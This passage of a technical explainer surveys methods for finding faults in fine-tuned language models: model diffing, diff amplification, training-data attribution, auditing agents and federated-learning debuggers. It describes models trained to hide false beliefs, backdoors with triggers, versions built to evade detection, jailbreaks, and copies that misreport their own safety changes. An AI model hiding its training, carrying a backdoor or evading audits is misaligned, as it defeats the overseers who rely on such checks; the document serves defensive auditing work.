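Training can raise a token's logit a lot without making the token likely enough for the copy to use it. Suppose that after "The weather today is", training raises the logit of "cake" from −5 to −2, while "sunny" stays at 9. The copy will almost never write "cake" there, but the rise of 3 still reveals its training. The comparison requires both models to use the same tokenizer, and it can't be done through a service that returns only a few likely tokens, because tokens like "cake" would be missing.

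The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Reward models score answers during training. In an earlier contest to uncover these beliefs, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs in a single pass. "Chocolate" was near the top of its list, and one of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. An investigator can then search the training data for a word like this.

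The choice of text affected the results. One false belief was about colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

A second version of the method groups words that tend to rise in the same places. It produced separate groups for cake baking and computer code when applied to a model trained on false facts about both. A third group was almost entirely words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Grouping could help with a customer's copy that has learned several tasks, though an investigator still has to decide which groups matter.

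### Exaggerating the difference

A rare fault can take thousands of runs to appear. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to bring it out sooner. The method generates an answer from adjusted logits:

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_copy + α(ℓ_copy − ℓ_parent)

Suppose there are only two possible first words, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful word's logit is 9 lower than the harmless one's in the parent and 7 lower in the copy. The parent produces the harmful word in about one in 8,100 answers, and the copy in about one in 1,100. With α = 1, the gap shrinks to 5, and the harmful word appears in about one in 150 answers.

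Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It then asked the copy an unrelated question about a user's marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an investigator would need about 30,000 ordinary runs or 89 amplified ones.

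The method also gave early warning of a change during training. The small model OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, but complied about once in 100 attempts after it. When that stage was 5% complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied once in 25. In a model with a backdoor, amplification made the hidden behaviour 100 times more common when the trigger was absent.

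Goodfire points out that the amplified rate is not the copy's real failure rate. If α is too large, the answers also become incoherent. An investigator can use the method to find a suspicious behaviour, but then has to confirm it on the unamplified copy.

### How much fine-tuning contributed to one response

The tuning contribution, or TuCo, which Nuti and colleagues introduced, is a number for a single response. At each layer, the same activations x go through both the parent's layer and the copy's. The parent's output is P, and F is the copy's output minus the parent's. After the last layer,

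TuCo = |sum of F| / (|sum of P| + |sum of F|)

where each sum runs over the layers and covers only the last token, and the bars mean adding up the sizes of all the numbers in the result. If the two totals are 80 for P and 20 for F, TuCo is 0.2.

Nuti and colleagues tested TuCo on nine chat models with up to 13 billion parameters, comparing each with its version from before chat training. TuCo should be higher for conversations than for ordinary web pages, because chat training uses conversations. It separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in eight of the models, but only 0.63 in the ninth.

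They also studied jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. These lowered TuCo, and in most of the models successful jailbreaks lowered it more than failed ones. A low score on a harmful answer can therefore mean that the fine-tuning meant to prevent it had little influence.

A high score doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the failure, because useful training also contributes to good answers. The investigator has to compare the failing response with normal responses from the same copy. Contributions at different layers can also point in opposite directions and cancel out in the sum. A small adapter may change a model much less than chat training does, so these results don't establish a normal range for a hospital's copy.

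### Testing the methods side by side

Researchers have usually tested different methods on different models, so the success rates don't show which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method decoded the main directions of the weight change into words, accounting for how later layers would transform those directions. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one connected with the backdoor. Diff Mining did as well as any method on the basic backdoors, but no method caught every backdoor. On versions designed to escape detection, some backdoors evaded the comparisons of outputs and activations, while others evaded the comparison of weights.

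Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false, because the control models showed the same signs. Scoring also required knowing a target word in advance, and a real investigator wouldn't know it.

Investigators with access only to answers can still compare models. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (February 2026) tested two ways to do this, using 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the model summarises each group. The other method feeds both sets of answers to a third model. A sparse autoencoder splits that model's activity into many separate features, and the method finds the features that appear more often for one set than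 the other. The researchers checked the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts.

The simple method was about as accurate as the other method, and its descriptions were easier to use. When the two methods were applied to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method's description of the newer version was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The other method's output was an increase in pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

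Both methods also detected harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips, although the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the simple method detected that the copy's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both reported shorter and worse answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the answers they collected from the copy stated the assumption, so a better way of summarising them would not have helped. Few of the prompts gave the copy a reason to state it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

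### Asking the copy what changed

A copy could in principle describe its own changes. Yoshida and colleagues tested this on 213 adapters that other people had made for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B and shared on Hugging Face. Many had nothing to do with safety, so any loss of safety was probably a side effect. They measured how each copy's response differed from its parent's on harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then asked the copies whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

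They also trained introspection adapters, which they add to a copy to help it answer such questions. Their new version receives the parent's output and the change from fine-tuning separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for copies the researchers had not used in this training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
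|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the copy directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Guessing at random | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| New introspection adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Copies without extra training did worse than random guessing, so an investigator should give no weight to their accounts of their own faults. The new adapter helped, but it barely beat always giving the most common answer when tested on Gemma in new categories. The adapter's written reports were better than those of the untrained copies and might help an investigator decide what to test first.

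### Planted faults and ordinary customer data

Most of these experiments used models in which researchers had planted one narrow change. A customer's training data is usually more varied, and its worst effect may be unintended and appear on few inputs. Success with planted changes may therefore be weak evidence that the methods would work in such cases.

ADL's developers found evidence for this when they mixed one planted set of false facts with an equal amount of unrelated text. The agent's score fell from 3 to 1, the lowest on a five-point scale. They concluded that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces because the model overfits to it. Goodfire's experiment with 5% bad advice also supports this, since the harmful answers became very rare without amplification. The missed assumption about gender is a further warning that even a planted change can stay hidden on ordinary prompts.

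However, Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, and Diff Mining did better than ADL at every ratio. The emoji and table findings came from commercial models with varied training, so the methods can detect changes that nobody planted. Mixing also doesn't always weaken a fault. The study of persona directions found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, though that experiment did not dilute the bad data with good data.

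The evidence suggests that these methods can find broad changes of subject or style in real copies, but a general search can easily miss a fault limited to unusual inputs. An investigator with a complaint knows at least one failing input, and running Diff Mining on similar text is more promising than running it on random web pages. Spanish text, for example, helped reveal the belief about Spanish answers. If the complaint is that a copy assumes its users are women, the investigator would likewise use prompts in which the user's gender affects the answer.

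A hospital's adapter should make medical words more likely, so a comparison with the parent will mostly show the effects of the hospital's intended training, and the harmful change can still be hard to find among them. A copy from a similar hospital that works properly could serve as a second reference, much like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. If both copies make the names of heart drugs more likely but only the failing one makes a particular wrong dose more likely, the dose deserves attention first. None of these experiments compared copies from different sites in one fleet, so it is unknown how much a second reference would help.

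## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

Comparing a copy with its parent can show that local training made a wrong dose more likely, but not which training examples were responsible. A site that can't find those examples may train its next copy to make the same mistake. Researchers call the search for these examples training-data attribution.

### Retraining without the suspects

Suppose a hospital fine-tuned its copy on 2,000 examples, 60 of which mention the wrong dose. These 60 are natural suspects, but the copy may have learned the mistake from something else. The only conclusive check is to train a new copy from the same parent without them and test it on the failing input. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence as a comparison of this kind:

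I = E[B(θ′) − B(θ)]

B measures the behaviour, for example the probability that the copy gives the wrong dose. θ stands for the weights trained on all the data, θ′ for the weights trained without the suspect data, and E for an average over repeated runs. A negative result means the suspect data was contributing to the failure.

The average is necessary because training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that this randomness affects retraining results, so one retrained copy isn't enough. The hospital also needs a control, since removing any 60 examples could change the copy a little. With five copies of each kind, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

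| Training data | Average failures in 100 runs | Range over five copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 examples | 40 | 33–46 |
| Without the 60 suspects | 3 | 1–6 |
| Without 60 random examples | 39 | 32–45 |

Here the 60 suspect examples together caused nearly all the failures, but this doesn't show that each one contributed.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is quick enough to repeat 15 times. But training five copies of the model to test each of the 2,000 examples separately would take 10,000 runs, so investigators need a shortlist of examples to test.

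### Ranking the examples

One way to make a shortlist is to calculate how a single training step on each example would affect the behaviour. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight rises. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss ℓ, which measures the model's error on an example, so

change in B ≈ −η (∇B · ∇ℓ)

where η is the size of the step. Take a model with two weights, in which ∇B is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. An example with a loss gradient of (−3, 0) moves the weights by (0.03, 0) and raises B by 0.06. An example with a loss gradient of (1, −2) moves them by (−0.01, 0.02), which leaves B unchanged. The first example is the better suspect. Influence functions, a more elaborate version, also estimate how the weights would settle after further training on the rest of the data.

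Other methods compare the model's internal activity on each training example with its activity during the failure, or have a language model read and score every example.

Rankings of training examples can differ even when the calculations are exact. Li and colleagues showed this with a small image classifier by changing the measure of behaviour, and by giving an example extra weight instead of removing it. An investigator should therefore measure the specific failure, such as the gap between the scores the model gives the wrong dose and the right one, rather than the model's general error. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of changing the data. The ranking can suggest which examples to remove, but confirming their effect requires retraining the model without them.

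### Examples that seem unrelated to the fault

The responsible examples may be about a different subject from the complaint. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, explain how this can happen. Take a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Fine-tuning has to raise its output by 2 on one example, (1, 1). Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises each weight by 1. The effects on other inputs are:

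| Input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | +2 |
| (0, 1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 |
| (10, 0) | +10 |

The largest change is on the input farthest from the training example. The size of the change depends on whether an input relies on the same combination of weights that training moved.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output on some other set of inputs. If fine-tuning uses few examples and moves the weights only slightly, then

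spillover ≥ c (γr/σ)²

Here r is the total error that fine-tuning had to correct, σ is the maximum sensitivity of the training examples' outputs to the weights, and c is a positive constant. γ measures how much the directions in which the examples push the weights overlap with the directions that affect outputs on the other inputs. Some spillover is unavoidable unless this overlap is zero.

In the experiments, penalising weight changes made them smaller, but large overlaps still produced large spillover. A small weight change is therefore weak evidence that an adapter is harmless. The experiments used only linear and small models, and the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, so the results can't be used to predict what 5,000 examples would do to a large language model. The spillover is still a reason to rank the whole training set, including the examples on other subjects.

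### What happened when researchers removed the suspects

Removing training examples works best on narrow faults. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes models trained on data with planted false facts, such as ones that named Canada in place of Italy. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each fact and retraining made the false answers less common.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a fault that nobody had planted. The model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests after training on 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as preferred. Goodfire ranked the pairs by comparing the model's internal activity on each one with the change in its behaviour. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. In many of these pairs, the harmful answer was labelled as preferred, and swapping the labels cut harmful answers by 78%. Twenty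 other models had written the answers, and leaving out the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%, though this may have removed more data.

The ranking cost about $30 in computing once Goodfire had built the method for this behaviour. A gradient method cost $320, and having a language model read everything cost $500. At the language model's price per example, reading all 5,000 of a customer's examples would cost about $7, so there is no need to skip any to save money.

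A fault is harder to remove when many training examples contribute to it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it misaligned on other subjects too. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 copies for each test. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth made almost no difference. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that some bad examples do more harm than others.

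The fall to 40% is small because 4,720 bad examples remained, and a random 5% of the original set, or 295 examples, was enough to produce the full effect. An investigator who removes some of the suspected examples and sees little improvement can't conclude that they were harmless.

Influence scores also depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. The investigator should therefore calculate the scores with the parent that the failing copy came from, even if the developer has since released a new one.

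Broad habits were the hardest to remove. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 varied examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples was generally no better than removing a random 10%. Even deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't make bold answers less common.

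The methods themselves could work. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, removed half the mixture and retrained:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
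| Changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| A classifier of internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0% |

Rosser and Lee's best explanation for the stubborn habits is that the parent already had them and almost any training as an assistant brought them out. When they trained the parent only on coding or reasoning problems, all seven habits appeared to some extent, though refusals became no more common than in the parent. An investigator can use the same control by fine-tuning the parent on unrelated data. If the fault still appears, the customer's examples are probably not its source.

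### A habit that came from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them, so there are no example answers to trace a behaviour back to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which means it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as ChatGPT did without it.

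OpenAI then compared training answers that contained the words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with the words. The habit also spread to answers produced without the Nerdy instructions, where it grew at nearly the same relative rate as in answers produced with them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in the coding tool Codex. The post does not report the conclusive check, which would be to retrain a model with only the reward removed.

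Customers who use reinforcement fine-tuning supply their own scoring rules. Investigators need those rules and the answers scored with them, as well as the training prompts.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

A developer can also prepare for tracing before anything goes wrong. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to report which dataset an answer came from. They give each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary, and use every training example in two forms:

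1. The ordinary form has the question and the answer.
2. The tracing form has a special debugging marker before the question, and the dataset's tag after the answer.

The training objective adds the losses from the two forms, with a weight β on the second:

L = L_ordinary + β L_tracing

To trace an answer later, the developer puts the debugging marker in front of the user's question. The model then adds a tag after its answer. Without the marker, it answers normally. Mo and colleagues also taught the models to refuse questions linked to a chosen tag, so a developer could block a suspect dataset while investigating it.

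Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, including medical questions and facts about invented authors. On new questions, the models named the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters was slightly more accurate, at 98.0% and 98.6%. An investigator could train such a classifier after an incident, as long as the customer had kept the data sorted by source. The built-in tags were more accurate than outside methods when Mo and colleagues restricted answers to a single letter, which left those methods almost no text to work with.

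Some questions needed facts from two sources. Mo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, which happened more than 99% of the time. This measure doesn't penalise extra, wrong tags.

High accuracy here means that the models could match questions to their datasets. Mo and colleagues did not retrain the models without the named dataset, so the tests don't show that this dataset caused the answer. If bad billing examples had made medical answers worse, the tag might well name the medical dataset. A hospital's sources would also resemble one another more than these five datasets did.

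The method has to be in place before the incident, because adding it to a finished copy requires more training. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

### Searching for text that a model repeats

Some faults leave recognisable text. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI, describes how AI agents traced such faults while its developers trained a model with 30 billion parameters from scratch. The training data came from six processing pipelines with more than 30 stages, which produced 1,053 subsets. Two shorter pilot runs had revealed some strange outputs:

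| What the pilot model did | Where the agents traced it |
|---|---|
| Produced what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a block of settings | Poorly cleaned configuration files in the code data |
| Answered a request for dinner ideas with a quiz on whether a sentence makes sense | A public question-and-answer set full of such quizzes |
| Wrote an endless series of nearly identical division problems | Artificial data generated from prompts with too little variety |

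The agents sorted the odd outputs into patterns, wrote a detector for each, and ran the detectors on all 1,053 subsets. People decided which matches to investigate first. The agents then examined the data saved at each processing stage to find where the fault had entered, and proposed a repair. People approved or rejected it, and the team retested the model after each approved repair.

The team resolved five problems, including faults in the training software, in about a month. But a full training run took hundreds of thousands of processor hours, so the team could not repeat it to test each cause separately. They changed the data and the training settings together between runs, so the later improvement doesn't prove that any one repair worked.

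A customer with 5,000 examples can use the same search and then run the retraining test that this team couldn't afford. Suppose a hospital's copy puts another clinic's telephone number in its letters. A text search finds the number in 40 examples, all exported from one old system. If the hospital saved its data after each processing step, it can also see whether the number was in the original letters or a formatting program inserted it. The hospital can then remove the 40 examples and retrain the model to test whether they caused the error.

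This approach works well for copied text and repeated formats, but a model that has become too willing to recommend surgery may not repeat any phrase from its training data.

### An agent that examines the data and both models

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to look for customers who fine-tune a model to get round its safeguards. The agent can read the training data, query the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run a standard set of harmful requests. It forms a hypothesis from the data, tests it on both versions, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

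The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits in which the agent detected the harmful model when the alarm threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| What the agent could do | Harmful audits detected |
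|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run the standard test | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question both models and adapt the test to the data | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and its own code | 56.2% |

At a detection rate of 56.2%, most of the agent's alarms would still be false because most customers are harmless. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, the agent catches about 6 and misses about 4. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 jobs, so roughly one alarm in twenty is correct.

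The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the 1% comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five datasets. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. At that rate, there would be about 540 false alarms, and only one alarm in 100 would be right.

A second audit would narrow the flagged jobs to about three harmful ones and one harmless one if its errors were independent of the first audit's. But a harmless job that was flagged once is likely to be flagged again, because some were flagged for a real reason. One harmless copy, trained on a little-used language, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

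Ordinary training data often has such side effects. *Concept Influence* reports that fine-tuning a model on a public set of assistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38% to 67%, but also harmful outputs by about 2%. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found that training on a carefully built set of about 260,000 preference pairs improved general performance but weakened resistance to certain harmful requests.

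An audit is more informative after a complaint, when there are fewer suspect copies and each is more likely to be faulty. If one in five of these copies is harmful and the error rates stay the same, about 93% of alarms are correct. However, Egler and colleagues tuned the alarm to detect deliberate misuse. They describe detecting subtle, accidental damage as an unsolved problem, and most complaints about a hospital's copy would probably involve that kind of damage.

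### When the customer will not share its data

A customer may be unable to share patient records or unwilling to share trade secrets. Without the data, an outside investigator may find little. In the audits, questioning the two models without it detected almost nothing. A customer could also withhold the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations, all of which Goodfire needed to study the effects of preference training, according to Ai2, which develops the OLMo models.

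The customer can still do much of the work itself. A developer can use model diffing to find words that training made more likely, then ask the customer to search its own files for them and return only the counts. If the customer has downloaded the weights, it can also rank its examples by influence. If the weights are secret, the ranking has to run where the weights and data are both available, usually on the host's servers. An automated job there could return row numbers for the customer to look up, so nobody at the developer reads the rows.

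Retraining doesn't require anyone to read the data either. A customer could upload each source as a separate file with a neutral name, such as "source 3". The host would then train copies that each leave out one file, and the customer would test them on the failing input. With ten sources, training five copies without each source and five on everything takes 55 runs. If the fault disappears only when source 3 is missing, the customer knows which file to examine. If two sources each cause the same fault, removing only one won't fix it, so the host has to leave out pairs.

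The control with unrelated data only needs the customer to provide a way to test for the failure. All the other checks need the customer to have kept the exact training files. If the customer has deleted them, the weights are the only evidence left. Similarly, the organiser in federated learning has to look for a faulty participant using only the updates that participants send.

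## Federated learning: finding the faulty participant without seeing its data

In federated learning, several participants train one shared model without pooling their data. The participants can be phones or organisations such as hospitals. A central server runs the training in rounds:

1. The server sends the current shared model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
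3. The participants send back their new weights, or the changes to the weights, but not the data.
4. The server combines these updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

If one hospital trains on wrongly labelled scans, the server can't find the mistake by looking at the scans, because it receives only a long list of numbers from each hospital.

### How one site changes everyone's model

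The most common way to combine the updates is federated averaging, which gives each site a weight in proportion to its data:

W = Σ (nₖ/n) Wₖ

Wₖ is the set of weights from site k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all sites. Suppose three hospitals send these values for a single weight in the model:

| Hospital | Training examples | Value if all are sound | Value with a fault at C |
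|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 2,000 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.08 | 2.06 |

Hospital C has only a fifth of the data, but its fault nearly doubles the shared value. A and B start the next round from 2.06, so the fault affects their training too.

When copies never merge, as with the retrained sepsis models, a fault in one hospital's training stays in that hospital's copy, and an investigator can look for the copy that differs. After federated averaging, every site has the same weights, so the investigator can't work out whose training caused the fault by comparing the sites' models.

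Personalised federated learning combines the two arrangements. Each site keeps part of the model local, such as the last few layers or an adapter, and sends only the rest for averaging. In another version, each site fine-tunes the finished shared model on its own data. To find out which part is at fault, an investigator should first replace the failing site's local part with another site's. If the failure disappears, the original local part is the likely cause, and the investigator can treat it like any other adapter. If the same failure occurs at many sites with different local parts, the shared part is more likely to be at fault.

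### Comparing the participants' neurons

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, describe a debugger for standard federated learning. It runs on the server, which can read each participant's weights but has no data to test them on. It works in five steps:

1. In every round, FedDebug saves each participant's model and the figures that the participant reports, such as its training error. If the errors rise, a developer can step back through the saved rounds in a simulation while the real training continues.
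2. FedDebug generates random images and keeps up to ten of them. By default, it keeps an image if at least five participants' models give it the same label and that group of participants has not already agreed on an earlier image.
3. It runs every participant's model on each image and records which neurons become active.
4. It leaves out each participant in turn and counts the active neurons that all the others share. The suspect is the participant whose absence leaves the most neurons in common.
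5. It recalculates the shared model without the suspect, starting from the round in which the trouble began, and training continues from the corrected model.

The images need no correct labels, because FedDebug compares the models only with each other. Suppose an image activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the models from A and C, neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6 in B's, and neurons 1, 4 and 6 in D's:

| Participant left out | Active neurons the others share |
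|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 |

D is therefore the suspect. To look for a second faulty participant, FedDebug removes D and repeats the comparison.

The replay in step 5 doesn't remove the fault completely, because after the first bad round the non-faulty participants also trained from a contaminated model, and their saved updates carry some of the fault. Removing all of it would require them to train again, and they may no longer have the same data.

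Gill and colleagues tested FedDebug on small photographs and handwritten digits, with 10 to 400 participants. When one participant had trained entirely on wrong labels, FedDebug identified it every time in all 36 set-ups, which had up to 50 participants. With two to seven faulty participants, it identified them with an average accuracy of 90.3%, but only 50 to 67% on the photographs when the network was ResNet-50 and there were 50 participants. In a separate test with two faulty participants, accuracy fell to 75% when the total number of participants reached 400. Finding one faulty participant took about 2% as long as a round of training.

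Milder faults were harder to find. When 40% of the faulty participant's labels were wrong, FedDebug found it about 58% of the time with one type of network and 87.5% with another. Such faults also do less damage, because averaging the participants' models dilutes them. With one faulty participant among ten, 60% wrong labels lowered the shared model's accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.1%.

The participants in the tests were also unrealistically similar. Some had more data than others, but none was deliberately given a different mix of subjects, whereas a cancer centre and a children's hospital would have different mixes.

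### Tracing one prediction to its contributors

A second system from the same team starts from a particular prediction and asks which participants contributed most to it. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, use the fact that the shared weights are an average. If a neuron receives the inputs z, its total before activation splits exactly into one part for each participant:

W·z = Σ (nₖ/n) (Wₖ·z)

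In the three-hospital example, an input of 2 gives a total of 2.06 × 2 = 4.12. Hospital A contributes 0.5 × 1.0 × 2 = 1.0, B contributes 0.72 and C contributes 2.4.

Some neurons hardly affect the answer, so TraceFL multiplies each participant's contribution to a neuron by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that neuron's output. It then adds up the results across the network, weighting later layers more heavily, and ranks the participants by their totals. These totals are estimates because the split between participants is exact only within a single neuron, and the inputs to later layers already depend on everyone's training.

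The team tested TraceFL, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, much more broadly than FedDebug. They trained 20,600 participant models on six datasets, including 107,180 images of colon tissue, 58,830 abdominal CT images and two collections of text. They used four kinds of network and up to 1,000 participants, though usually only ten took part in each round. TraceFL identified a responsible participant about 99% of the time.

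For correct predictions, the researchers counted an answer as right if the top-ranked participant had any training data with the predicted label. This made the test easier, because several participants could meet that condition. The test on wrong predictions is closer to an investigation. TraceFL had to find the one participant in ten whose data had one label swapped for another, for example cancer-associated tissue labelled as fat. TraceFL averaged 99.3%, while FedDebug averaged 32% on the image datasets. On the two medical datasets, FedDebug scored 0% when participants had the most uneven mixes of labels.

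The comparison favours TraceFL because FedDebug looks for a model that behaves oddly in general, whereas a single swapped label is a narrow fault. TraceFL also starts with a known wrong prediction. Even so, FedDebug's fall from 100% to 32% shows how much its earlier result depended on the participants being similar and the fault being severe.

### Extending the method to generated text

TraceFL handles only classification, in which the model picks one label from a fixed list. In January 2026, Gill, Humayun and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *ProToken*. For each token the shared model writes, ProToken takes the input to a layer and runs it through each participant's version of that layer. It scores each participant by weighting the outputs by their effect on the token, then adds up that participant's scores over the whole answer. To save time, it examines only two layers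 in each of the model's last few blocks.

The researchers tested ProToken by planting a fault whose source they knew. Two of six participants trained on examples in which a strange trigger phrase always led to a refusal. When the shared model refused a prompt containing the phrase, the cause had to be one of those two. ProToken ranked one of them first 98.62% of the time on average over 16 set-ups. In a larger test, 25 of 55 participants had the planted examples, and accuracy was 92% for one model and 95% for another. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time in the first test and 45% of the time in the second.

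The largest model had 1 billion parameters. A trigger phrase leaves a much clearer trace than a fault such as slightly outdated advice about a drug. ProToken converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, so it always ranks some participant first, even if the parent model had the fault before federated training began. An investigator should run the failing prompt through the parent model before blaming a participant.

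### Generating examples in place of private data

Developers can also look for what is wrong with the data without seeing any real examples. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), Google researchers Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues used federated learning to train a second model that produces artificial examples resembling the participants' data, which developers then inspect.

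In one experiment, the researchers simulated a keyboard app with a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences, so that "Good day" became a single unknown word. Developers would see more unknown words but would not know why. They introduced the bug into 10% of the sentences in posts by 342,477 users of a programming forum, and trained a small model to generate unknown words. Without the bug, the model's most likely words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, they included "i have", "i am" and "you can". The spaces in these entries show developers that the fault is in the step that splits text into words.

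The other experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting. An update had inverted the images on half the phones, turning dark pixels light. The researchers trained one image generator on data from users whose app worked well and another on data from users whose app worked badly. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious.

A generator can memorise private data, so the researchers limited each user's influence on it and added random noise. They measured this protection by ε. Apart from a small chance of failure, adding or removing one user's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a lower ε means more privacy. In the text experiment ε was 9.22, which allows a factor of about 10,000. The image experiment used only ten users per round, and its ε of about 10 million offered no real protection. The researchers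 calculated that an app with 2 million users, 1,000 of them in each round, could reduce ε to between 1.48 and 2.38 with images of the same quality.

A network of 50 hospitals has many fewer participants than that, so hiding one hospital's influence would take far more noise, and that noise could also hide the fault. *GS-WGAN* (2020) repeated the inverted-image test while sending about 150,000 bytes instead of 39 million, but its ε was still about 600.

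Generated examples show what kind of fault occurred but not which participant is responsible. Developers can narrow the search by training separate generators for groups of devices, such as those with the old and new versions of an app. This gives them examples of the fault to use alongside the kind of fleet statistics that Microsoft used for Windows.

### Why protecting the updates hides the culprit

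FedDebug, TraceFL and ProToken all need each participant's own weights, but those weights can reveal private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google give the example of a model that predicts the next word a phone user will type (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016). Some of its weights change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed.

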